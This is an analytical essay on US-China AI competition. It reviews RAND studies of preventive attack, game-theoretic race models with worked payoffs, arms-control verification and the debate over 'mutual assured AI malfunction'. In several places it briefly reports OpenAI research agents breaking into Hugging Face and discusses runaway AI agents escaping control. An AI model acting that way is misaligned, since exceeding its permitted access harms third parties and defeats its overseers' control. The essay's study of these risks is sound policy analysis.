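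He thinks competition makes four kinds of crisis more likely: terrorist attacks, loss of control, and two kinds of war between states. One is a "flash war", named after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated military systems react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people understand what is happening. In the other, a state attacks a rival because it believes the rival will soon have AI that could, for example, disable its nuclear weapons. He calls this preemptive war, though it matches what RAND's authors call preventive attack.

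Brundage's case is weakest where he moves from companies to wars, because hurried product launches are good evidence that businesses skimp on safety but weak evidence of whether a government would attack another country. Mueller also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, which would make a flash war unlikely. Yet people had time to decide in past wars, and Brundage worries that AI would take that time away.

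Events since then partly support Brundage's account of companies. The Hugging Face break-in fits it because OpenAI had resumed testing before it understood what its agents were doing. But companies have also slowed down at times. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused training, although only after security failures.

Brundage wants countries to agree on minimum safety and security standards, verify that others are following them, and reward those that do. Countries that violate them could lose access to advanced chips, and in extreme cases a coalition could threaten military action. He distinguishes this from a preemptive war because the target would have violated clear standards, though a country that had never accepted those standards might not see the difference.

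### How Brundage's forecasts have held up

Brundage made several forecasts with dates, so it is possible to check his premise that AI will improve quickly.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics | End of 2025 | Too early, though AI has since proved famous conjectures |
| Biological attacks become dramatically easier | End of 2025 | Not shown in Active Site's laboratory trial, which used AI models from mid-2025 |
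| AI transforms cybersecurity | End of 2025 | Partly right but early. The clearest jump came with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Computers do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | End of 2027 | Not yet, and AI's abilities are still uneven |

Brundage's forecast for 2027 has a year left. It looks ambitious, because "almost every" task includes many that AI still does unreliably, and his earlier dates were mostly too soon. But he was right about the direction, and being wrong by a year or two would barely change his argument. The forecast is mainly about what AI will be able to do, and he expected people to keep some jobs for longer, so slow adoption by businesses would not prove him wrong.

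Experts still disagree about where AI is heading, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sets out three competing views. But progress since 2025 makes Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years look too long, which weakens her case for acceleration. If AGI is only a few years away, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they would gain little by hurrying.

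Kreps's case for openness does not depend on that estimate, and governments could take her advice about openness without taking her advice about speed. Brundage wants much the same openness, and both suggest tracking computing power. They disagree about speed, where the early Cold War supports Brundage more than Kreps. He points out that the nuclear rivalry became fairly stable only after a long period in which the two sides worked out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, invested in diplomacy and got their militaries talking. A faster arms race would have left less time for this.

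The collection's editors think the choice depends on whether Brundage is right about the effects of competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes openness less likely. The record of AI companies gives a fairly good answer to the first question, but governments have little experience so far that bears on the second.

### When a state would attack a rival's AI programme

In RAND's study of preventive attack, Burdette and Demelash (2025) are more cautious than Brundage about the risk of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether the pursuit of AGI could tempt states to go to war to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. The study came out as a working paper in May 2025, and RAND's later version is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

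They expect an attack to depend on four things:

- **The shift in power.** Leaders are more likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and if they think the change will be fast and the first country's lead will last.
- **Whether force would work.** An attack has to delay the rival enough to be worthwhile.
- **What it would cost.** The costs include retaliation and the risk of a general war.
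- **Whether conflict is coming anyway.** A leader who expects the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger has less to lose by fighting now.

All four are judgments that leaders make in advance, so any of them can be mistaken. All four also have to favor an attack for a leader to launch one. A leader who expects AGI to transform the world may still hold back if an attack would achieve little or bring nuclear retaliation.

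After analyzing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, though they give no percentage in their summary. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

That second finding is surprising, because the country that is behind seems to have more to fear. One likely explanation is that a country that already has AGI knows what it can do and may expect to win a fight. A country that is behind would have to take a huge risk based on guesses about a technology that does not exist yet. It may also hope to catch up by copying or stealing the technology.

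If this is right, the United States may be the more likely attacker, since it leads in AI. American discussions often focus on protecting American data centers, but Chinese leaders have reason to worry about theirs. At least one analyst has publicly urged Washington to consider military strikes if China gets close to AGI first. Such strikes would be meant to prevent a Chinese monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash consider the less likely motive for an attack.

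Other authors think force is much more likely. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney explains that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence, and to attack the rival's data centers or power supplies. Much of the disagreement is about the first item on Burdette and Demelash's list. If leaders believed that a rival's AI threatened their country's survival, they would accept much greater losses to stop it.

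### What nuclear history suggests

Burdette and Demelash draw on research about preventive war and the spread of nuclear weapons. Mueller likewise notes that most ways of attacking an AI programme, from missile strikes to sabotage and assassination, are ones that states have used or considered against nuclear programmes. Three cases show how the four conditions can work in practice.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some Americans called for a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the government never launched one. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and again decided against it. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back, but it continued its nuclear work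 in secret.

Israel had one main target and a weak opponent. The US expected both of its rivals to become more dangerous, but it held back because they were much larger countries and the risk of a long war was greater. An AI race between the US and China resembles the American cases more than the Israeli one, and both countries now have nuclear weapons. This supports the judgment that a preventive war is unlikely.

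The first case also shows that a monopoly does not always tempt its owner to attack. But leaders who expected AGI to set off an intelligence explosion might think they had much more to gain from preserving a monopoly than leaders did in 1949.

An attack may set back an AI programme less than a nuclear one, because a company can copy a model to another data center in advance, while a country that loses its only reactor may need years to replace it. Training a new model is harder to protect if it requires a few enormous data centers. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the RAND study therefore recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attacker can't stop the work by hitting a few sites.

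In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attack fits Mueller's warning that AI facilities could become targets in a war about something other than AGI. If the US and China fought over Taiwan, for example, either might bomb the other's data centers to weaken its economy or armed forces. The other side could easily mistake this for an attempt to win the AI race, and escalate.

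### The risk of convincing leaders

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the study that if leaders are more likely to attack when they believe powerful AI is coming, persuading them of this could make war more likely. He doesn't recommend keeping leaders uninformed, but he thinks the argument for informing them is less straightforward than it first appears.

RAND's programme has this problem too, since its researchers urge officials to take AGI seriously. But if the researchers said nothing, officials would be as unprepared as Mitre and Predd fear.

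Clark's term "AGI-pilled" covers several beliefs that don't have to go together. A leader can think that AGI is coming soon without thinking that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. Burdette and Demelash find that the danger is greatest when leaders hold both beliefs, but the evidence for the second is much weaker than the evidence for the first. Officials who hear that AGI could arrive this decade should also hear why it would probably leave nuclear deterrence intact.

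## When racing and when restraint is rational

Leaders who believe AGI is coming soon must decide whether to race for it. In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher recalls that many students, after understanding the argument that superintelligence threatens humanity's survival, ask why anyone is still building it. A common answer, which the teacher disputes, is that each side builds it because it expects the other to. Whether that answer is right depends on how much danger racing creates and who bears it.

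That answer comes from the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Betrayal is the dominant choice for each prisoner, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. If both betray, the outcome is an equilibrium, because neither could have done better by changing only their own choice. Some games have more than one equilibrium, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

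### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) replaces the prisoners with two countries, such as the United States and China. Without knowing what the other will choose, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A. The other receives B, the value of adopting a technology that someone else built.

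If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, uncontrolled AGI and war.

Before counting the danger, a country that accelerates alone can expect to gain:

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

A country's gain from accelerating is the improvement in its chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, there are two equilibria, one in which both keep to the baseline and one in which both accelerate. Both countries prefer the baseline, but each will choose it only if it expects the other to do the same.

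For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 20 percent. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.3 × 60 = 18. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, although each would be 10 better off if neither did. If c is 30, two cautious countries have no reason to accelerate.

Raising B makes restraint easier. Ding's view that countries gain most from spreading AI through their economies implies that second place is worth a lot, so they gain less by accelerating. Someone who expects AGI to produce a wonder weapon would put B far below A.

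Oddly, both countries in the model bear c in full as soon as one accelerates, even if the cautious one finishes first. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore adds no danger by accelerating too, so that is always its best choice. Restraint can never be dominant, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

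They also examine what happens if the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. Suppose both agree to keep to the baseline, and if either cheats, both accelerate from then on. The cheater gets a head start only if AGI arrives before the other responds. Leaving aside what the countries earn along the way, their formula implies that the agreement holds if:

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

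If c is 10 and the gain from cheating is 18, a one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating gains only 1.8 on average and loses 10, so the agreement holds. At 60 percent, cheating gains 10.8, which exceeds the loss, and the agreement collapses. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice that the other side has cheated, so restraint is easier if countries can detect cheating quickly and harder if AGI is very close.

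Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries must be able to verify what each other is doing as well as agree about the danger. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of a shared danger leading rivals to restrain themselves. But that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years, so it is a better example of why verification matters.

### Sabotage, wonder weapons and shared risk

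Philip Root's paper for RAND adds sabotage and preemptive strikes. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a simple game between the United States and China and makes it more complicated in stages:

1. **A single game.** Each country chooses between cooperation and sabotage. The economy grows most if both cooperate, but sabotage is dominant, so both choose it.
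2. **Wonder weapons.** A breakthrough in AGI can now produce a destabilizing weapon, so falling behind endangers a country's security as well as its growth.
3. **Repetition.** The countries meet again and again and can respond to what happened before.
4. **Preemptive strikes.** Each can attack before the other gets further ahead, and each knows that the other can too.
5. **Shared risk.** Dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation build up and threaten both countries.

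Root finds that wonder weapons, repetition and preemptive strikes all make the competition worse, and that only shared risk could create conditions for cooperation. The result for repetition is surprising because Abraham and colleagues find that repeated choices can help sustain restraint. The findings may differ because Root introduces wonder weapons first. A threat to retaliate later does little to restrain a country that expects its rival to be helpless by then.

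A country can't push all of a shared risk onto its rival, so if the danger builds up, competition may be worthwhile at first and a mistake later. Suppose each round of competition is worth 10 to a country but raises its expected loss by 4 in the first round, 8 in the second, and 12 in the third. The country is better off stopping before the third round, even if it cares nothing about its rival.

The cooperation Root describes would support nonproliferation (keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading) without necessarily slowing the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing to build their own.

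### When a second racer adds to the danger

The following example is invented and does not come from RAND. It drops Abraham and colleagues' assumption that a second racer adds no risk.

Two countries each choose whether to race. A lone racer gains V and the other country loses V. If both race, neither gains on the other. Racing can also cause a catastrophe that costs each country L. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one country races and p2 if both do. The payoffs are:

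- **Neither races:** 0 for each country.
- **One races:** V − p1 × L for the racer, and −V − p1 × L for the other.
- **Both race:** −p2 × L for each country.

With V at 10 and L at 100, small changes in the probabilities produce three different games.

| p1 | p2 | Lone racer | Country left behind | Each country if both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 5 | −15 | −12 | Racing is dominant |
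| 0.12 | 0.20 | −2 | −22 | −20 | Two equilibria |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | −2 | −22 | −25 | Restraint is dominant |

The top row shows a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each side whether the rival holds back (5 instead of 0) or races (−12 instead of −15), so both race and end up at −12, although both could have had 0 by holding back.

In the middle row, a country whose rival holds back should do the same, because racing would give it −2 instead of 0. But if the rival races, the country does better by racing too, since it gets −20 instead of −22. A country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to race, so mistrust alone can start a race that neither side wants.

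In the bottom row, holding back is better even if the rival races (−22 instead of −25). The country that holds back loses its position, but it would lose even more by racing too, because of the added danger.

Starting a race is worthwhile if V exceeds p1 × L, the danger a lone racer creates, while joining one is worthwhile if V exceeds (p2 − p1) × L, the danger a second racer adds. So someone can consistently oppose starting a race but favor joining one.

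In a fourth case, p1 is 0.05 and p2 is 0.20. A lone racer then gets 5, the other country gets −15, and each gets −20 if both race, so each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A country can gain by committing first, for example by announcing a crash programme and hoping that its rival gives up. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their assumptions, but it arises easily if a second racer adds enough danger.

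Beliefs about first-mover advantage matter just as much. If V is 20 instead of 10, racing is the dominant strategy in all three rows of the table. A leader who overestimates how much the winner will gain from AGI could therefore start a race even if they judge the dangers correctly.

If L doubles along with V, however, the results return to what they were. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prize and the danger do rise together. They say that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the countries face a "trust dilemma", which corresponds to the middle row.

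The argument works against anyone who cites a wonder weapon as a reason to race but ignores the dangers of something so powerful. It does not show that the danger grows along with the advantage. A specialized cyber weapon, for example, might give its owner a large advantage and still be fairly easy to control.

### What the example leaves out

Real rivals differ in their strengths and in what they want. Suppose first place is worth 20 to one country and 10 to the other. In the middle row, the first country races whatever its rival does. The rival's best response is to race too, so one eager country is enough to start the race.

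The countries also choose at different times. In the middle row, a country that visibly holds back first gives its rival a good reason to do the same, but in the top row the rival would take advantage. Whether it is wise to hold back first could therefore depend on a few percentage points of risk that nobody can measure.

The example has only two players, so mutual restraint carries no danger. In reality, another state or a company could cause a catastrophe while both countries hold back. Slowing down also delays medicines and other benefits, which the example leaves out, but it might give researchers time to reduce p1 and p2. A government could also combine racing and restraint, for instance by speeding up work on biological defenses while delaying the most dangerous models.

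The security specialists' answers to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that estimates of the danger vary far more than the numbers in the table. Officials can use a model like this one to identify what they disagree about, such as whether a second racer would add much to the danger, but not to determine which game their government is in.

### What players chose in Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise put people in a similar position without assigning them payoffs. Predd, Chessen and Smith report on six runs, which would involve about 60 to 100 people at the usual 10 to 16 players a session. According to Girven, the series as a whole draws on policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

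The players first faced China's crash programme to reach AGI, and then an American company that claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China that would protect people in the longer term.

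The players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures include many of the checks that might catch a mistaken belief about AGI.

In terms of the worked example, the first camp thought it was in the top row and the second thought it was in one of the others. The scenario may also have nudged players toward racing. It opens with China already committed to racing, so players had to decide whether to join a race, which is right in the middle row even though starting one is wrong.

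Players did agree that the government needed better information. They wanted it to be able to check technical claims about AI and to assess quickly whether a lead in AGI would last and what it would be good for. They also wanted a framework for dealing with AI companies before a crisis. These capabilities would help a government whichever game it was in, and could keep it from racing in response to a false claim.

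### Where American and Chinese interests overlap

The United States and China can approach different AI problems differently. Chase and Marcellino's August 2025 paper examines where each of the five hard problems gives the two countries reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. In the table below, the judgments marked "inference" follow from the definitions of the problems and are not Chase and Marcellino's.

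| Problem | Main pressure | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | Competition, possibly conflict | One country's decisive advantage is the other's vulnerability | Inference |
| Shifts in national power | Competition | Influence is relative, so one side's gain is often the other's loss | Inference |
| Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction | Cooperation | Neither country can manage misuse alone | Chase and Marcellino |
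| Loss of control | Cooperation | Neither country can manage runaway AI agents alone | Chase and Marcellino |
| Instability | Conflict, but also a reason to talk | Misunderstandings could lead to a war that neither side wants | Chase and Marcellino |

They don't expect cooperation to happen by itself. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) quotes their call for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" to begin right away. The talks would aim to lay a foundation for later cooperation where possible and to keep the competition from turning into an avoidable war.

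The second purpose matters even if the two governments never agree to slow down. In the middle row of the worked example, a conversation that made each side a little more confident in the other's restraint could prevent a race. In the top row, both sides would race even if they trusted each other completely, so talking couldn't prevent the race, but it might still keep it from becoming violent.

The problems overlap in practice, which makes cooperation harder than it looks in the table. For example, if the United States showed China how it tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, it might also reveal what its best models can do. An official worried mainly about wonder weapons could veto an exchange that an official worried about terrorism wants.

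### Why verification is so difficult

An agreement to hold back would need a way to catch cheating. In the collection from Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian AI are so entangled that inspections would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's aircraft or tanks. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

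One proposal is to make AI-enabled weapons easy to distinguish from civilian products instead of trying to limit AI itself. Governments have created such differences before, often for other reasons. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put missiles in hardened underground silos for protection but kept space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

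AI tends to remove differences between military and civilian equipment. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it could pass for a cargo ship. A company's delivery drones could become military drones after a software change.

### The case for an AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would keep military AI recognizable. Its rules might require military systems to:

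- carry a digital watermark that identifies them as military
- run on special hardware or on networks cut off from civilian ones
- record their reasoning in a form that people can check
- undergo regular audits

The members would share military AI or offer security guarantees only to countries that followed the rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, works similarly. It kept sensitive technology from India until it granted a contested exemption in 2008.

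Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose such rules alone, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have built competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. They also think an agreement between the United States and China would leave out too many other states and companies.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Retailers pay more for wood certified as sustainable. In the Kimberley Process, which tracks the diamond trade across 86 countries, governments provide customs checks that companies could not run themselves.

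Governments are big customers for AI too, but they may have less leverage than these cases suggest. A retailer can buy wood from many suppliers, whereas only a few companies make the most advanced AI. A government that wanted the best model might hesitate to exclude the company that makes it for breaking the cartel's rules.

Vaynman and Volpe admit that the cartel would fail if states could gain too much by cheating. It would work only if a secret lead was short and brought a limited advantage, and if reaching AGI first did not let a state eliminate its rivals. This means V would have to be fairly small, so a cartel would be easiest to set up when racing was least tempting. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, these conditions are more realistic than many supporters of racing assume, but leaders would have to believe that deterrence would hold.

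A watermark can show that a system is military, but a missing watermark does not show that a system is civilian, because a government could leave it off a secret weapon. Auditors would see only the systems that members declared. The cartel might therefore make honest governments easier to trust without making cheating much easier to detect.

Rules for labelling weapons would also do little about the race to build AGI, since most of that work is commercial. For example, they would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because those were a company's research models.

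The dead zone is a smaller obstacle to finding out how fast a country is developing AI. If inspectors could measure how many chips had trained a model and for how long, they would not need to know what the model was for. Kreps and Brundage both favor tracking computing power. Such checks would expose fewer secrets, but a country could hide a data center or find a way to train powerful models with fewer chips.

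### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it made little progress. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to a May 2026 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

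According to Carnegie's analysis, Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. The models support that advice as long as verification is poor, because China could use the chips immediately but the United States couldn't check whether China was keeping its commitments.

In July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment proposed what it calls safety in parallel. The two countries would share information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous AI capabilities, but would not have to make identical commitments. They could use official talks for sensitive subjects and meetings between private experts for the rest. This avoids much of the verification problem, because a country that receives a useful safety technique benefits from it even if the other side breaks its promises.

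This approach has some support in China. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, has published a proposal that names misuse by nonstate actors as perhaps the most promising subject for the renewed dialogue. The proposal suggests starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse.

US policy includes elements of both racing and restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed rogue AI agents and attacks by nonstate groups with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September 2026. President Trump said later that month that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. The United States was nevertheless planning in early October to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, so that both governments could act before a problem spreads, according to *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). In an interview in which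 he also discussed AI risks, Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese."

A warning system is compatible with that position, because neither country would have to slow down. It could also keep the United States from mistaking an attack by a runaway AI for an attack by China, an error that players feared in RAND's Robot Insurgency games.

Making catastrophes less harmful could, in theory, also make racing more attractive. If a warning system cut L from 100 to 70 in the worked example, two countries that were racing in the top row would each lose 8.4 instead of 12. But racing would become the dominant strategy in the bottom row, where both countries had been holding back. The United States and China are already competing hard, so the reduction in losses seems more relevant than the added incentive to race.

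A government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and even OpenAI was slow to notice that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

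## Deterring attacks on AI projects

RAND researchers think a war to stop a rival's AI programme is unlikely, but they want to make it even less likely. Under the best-known proposal for doing so, which comes from outside RAND, governments would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. RAND researchers have criticized this proposal and offered alternatives that rely more on surviving an attack than on threatening one.

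### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI. They expect rivals to answer any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, and think this prospect will discourage such bids.

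Any state that can sabotage AI projects can threaten to do so against any state that seeks dominance. China could therefore use MAIM against an American crash programme, just as the United States could use it against a Chinese one. A state might escalate from spying on a project to spoiling its training runs through covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing its data centers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat to work because a state building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the AI. The state could use the AI to dominate them, or the AI itself could threaten everyone. They also think AI projects are easy to sabotage, so states will be tempted to do it whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Their proposals, such as talks about which activities would provoke an attack, are meant to make this situation more orderly.

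MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. By the same reasoning, a country that made its data centers impossible to attack would seem to be preparing to dominate other countries.

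### RAND's objections and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded for RAND the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later restated several of their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

The RAND authors doubt that the threat is credible, arguing that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects depend on data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, that most labs have lax security, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. The disagreement is partly about how much an attack has to achieve. A threat to spoil one training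 run is more believable than a threat to cripple an industry because it is much easier to carry out, but the attack would delay the rival less.

A state would also have to know when to attack. Rehman and colleagues think that intelligence about a rival's AI would be too poor to justify starting a war, and that progress toward superintelligence has no obvious threshold for attacking. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit.

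Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call intelligence recursion, AI research and development that runs without people. They add that red lines can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that the US might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how bad the attack would have to be. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, so the only uncertainty is about the response. With AI research, a rival may not know whether anyone has crossed the line, because the change from AI doing most of the research to AI doing all of it may not be visible from outside.

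MAIM might also give countries a reason to rush, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could use it to block the attack. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the process at months to years. Even that longer period would give rivals time to respond only if they noticed the recursion when it began.

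Another objection is that a state has little to lose by ignoring the threat. Rehman and colleagues point out that stopping an AI programme leaves a state in essentially the same position as having a rival destroy it, because the programme is gone either way. Suppose, as an invented example, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a country and that sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping its programme for good. Ignoring the cost of the research, carrying on is worth 10 on average and giving up is worth nothing, so the country carries on. The threat would deter it only if the attack also did other damage worth more than about 11.

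Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rivals could direct their threats only at the riskiest methods, such as recursion. If a slower, safer method were worth 40 to the country in the example, the country would switch to it once the chance of losing the risky programme rose above 60 percent. This is a good reply, but it makes MAIM a way to influence how states build superintelligence more than to prevent them from building it.

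The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, compared MAIM with standard conditions for deterrence, drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work. *Refining MAIM* concludes that the current proposal does not meet those conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja consider some comparisons of this kind unhelpful because nuclear deterrence has survived even when its own assumptions came under strain.

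Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and sabotaging it is self-defense. Their answer depends on what the sabotaged project is for. Private companies do most of the AI work in the United States, and an attacker could mistake a company trying to build a better product for a government trying to dominate the world.

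The most serious objection in RAND's critique is that MAIM could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other obsessively and might start a war over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce them. Fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that adopted it would also have to prepare the attacks, perhaps by secretly breaking into a rival's data centers. A rival that discovered the break-in could not easily tell whether it was a precaution or the start of an attack.

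### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when each superpower's ability to retaliate discouraged the other from striking first. Under MAIM, states would always have to be ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption instead of retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

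In his own strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, because new scientific ideas will need testing and factories will need time to make new products. There would then be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. Mazarr expects the main danger to be a series of separate crises, such as terrorist attacks and AI systems that escape control. The Hugging Face break-in was a mild example of such a crisis.

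His strategy has four parts:

- **Restraint and reassurance.** The US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would cooperate against shared dangers and avoid using AI to subjugate others.
- **Intelligence.** The US would learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, and get better at detecting misuse and runaway systems and at tracing attacks.
- **Continued investment.** The US would keep developing and using AI so that it did not fall decisively behind and become desperate.
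- **Resilience.** The US would protect its AI industry from attack and prepare the rest of society to keep working through AI-related disasters.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part, and it is also the easiest to justify, because it would help even if China broke every promise. A promise not to attack is easy to make and break, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. Still, such a promise could make it easier to take later steps, such as telling each other about AI accidents.

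The strategy's greatest weakness is that it may be wrong about how fast AI will progress. Mazarr thinks leaders on all sides will probably see that progress is gradual and uneven, and that this will calm them. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change their minds. Fully automated AI research is the most obvious candidate, and Hendrycks and Khoja base much of their case on it.

### Three ways to avert an attack

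Karl Mueller describes the options more broadly in his chapter of the collection from Kreps and colleagues. He writes that a state can make a preventive attack fail ("protect and preempt"), make it too damaging for the attacker ("threaten and respond"), or make it unnecessary ("reassure and reward").

A state can make an attack fail by shooting down missiles, hiding or hardening its facilities, or building spares. It pays for most of this even if no one ever attacks. It also has to protect many targets, because an attacker can choose whichever data center, power line or researcher is left exposed. Mueller's label includes "preempt" because a state could also destroy a rival's weapons before the rival uses them, though this could start the war the state was trying to avoid.

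Good defenses may not deter an attack if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. Suppose stopping a rival's AI programme is worth 100 units to the attacker and an attack has a 5 percent chance of success, so each attempt is worth 5 on average. A missile strike isn't worthwhile if the attacker loses 20 by launching it, but a cyberattack is worthwhile if the attacker loses only 1, and the attacker can keep trying.

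A state can deter attacks on its AI projects by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Mueller thinks American and Chinese nuclear and conventional forces already do much to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged server isn't credible. Threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI programme may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its programme to destroy a more advanced one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The threatened punishment therefore has to extend beyond AI. Clear red lines make the threat more believable, but they also show a rival how far it can safely go.

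The remaining approach is to make peace attractive enough that an attack seems unnecessary. Mueller points to Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly. The US could offer to share some technology, let others see more of its work, or even deliberately leave its data centers open to attack. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. But a reputation for hostility is hard to change, and Mueller expects this approach to work better with other countries than between the US and China, at least for now.

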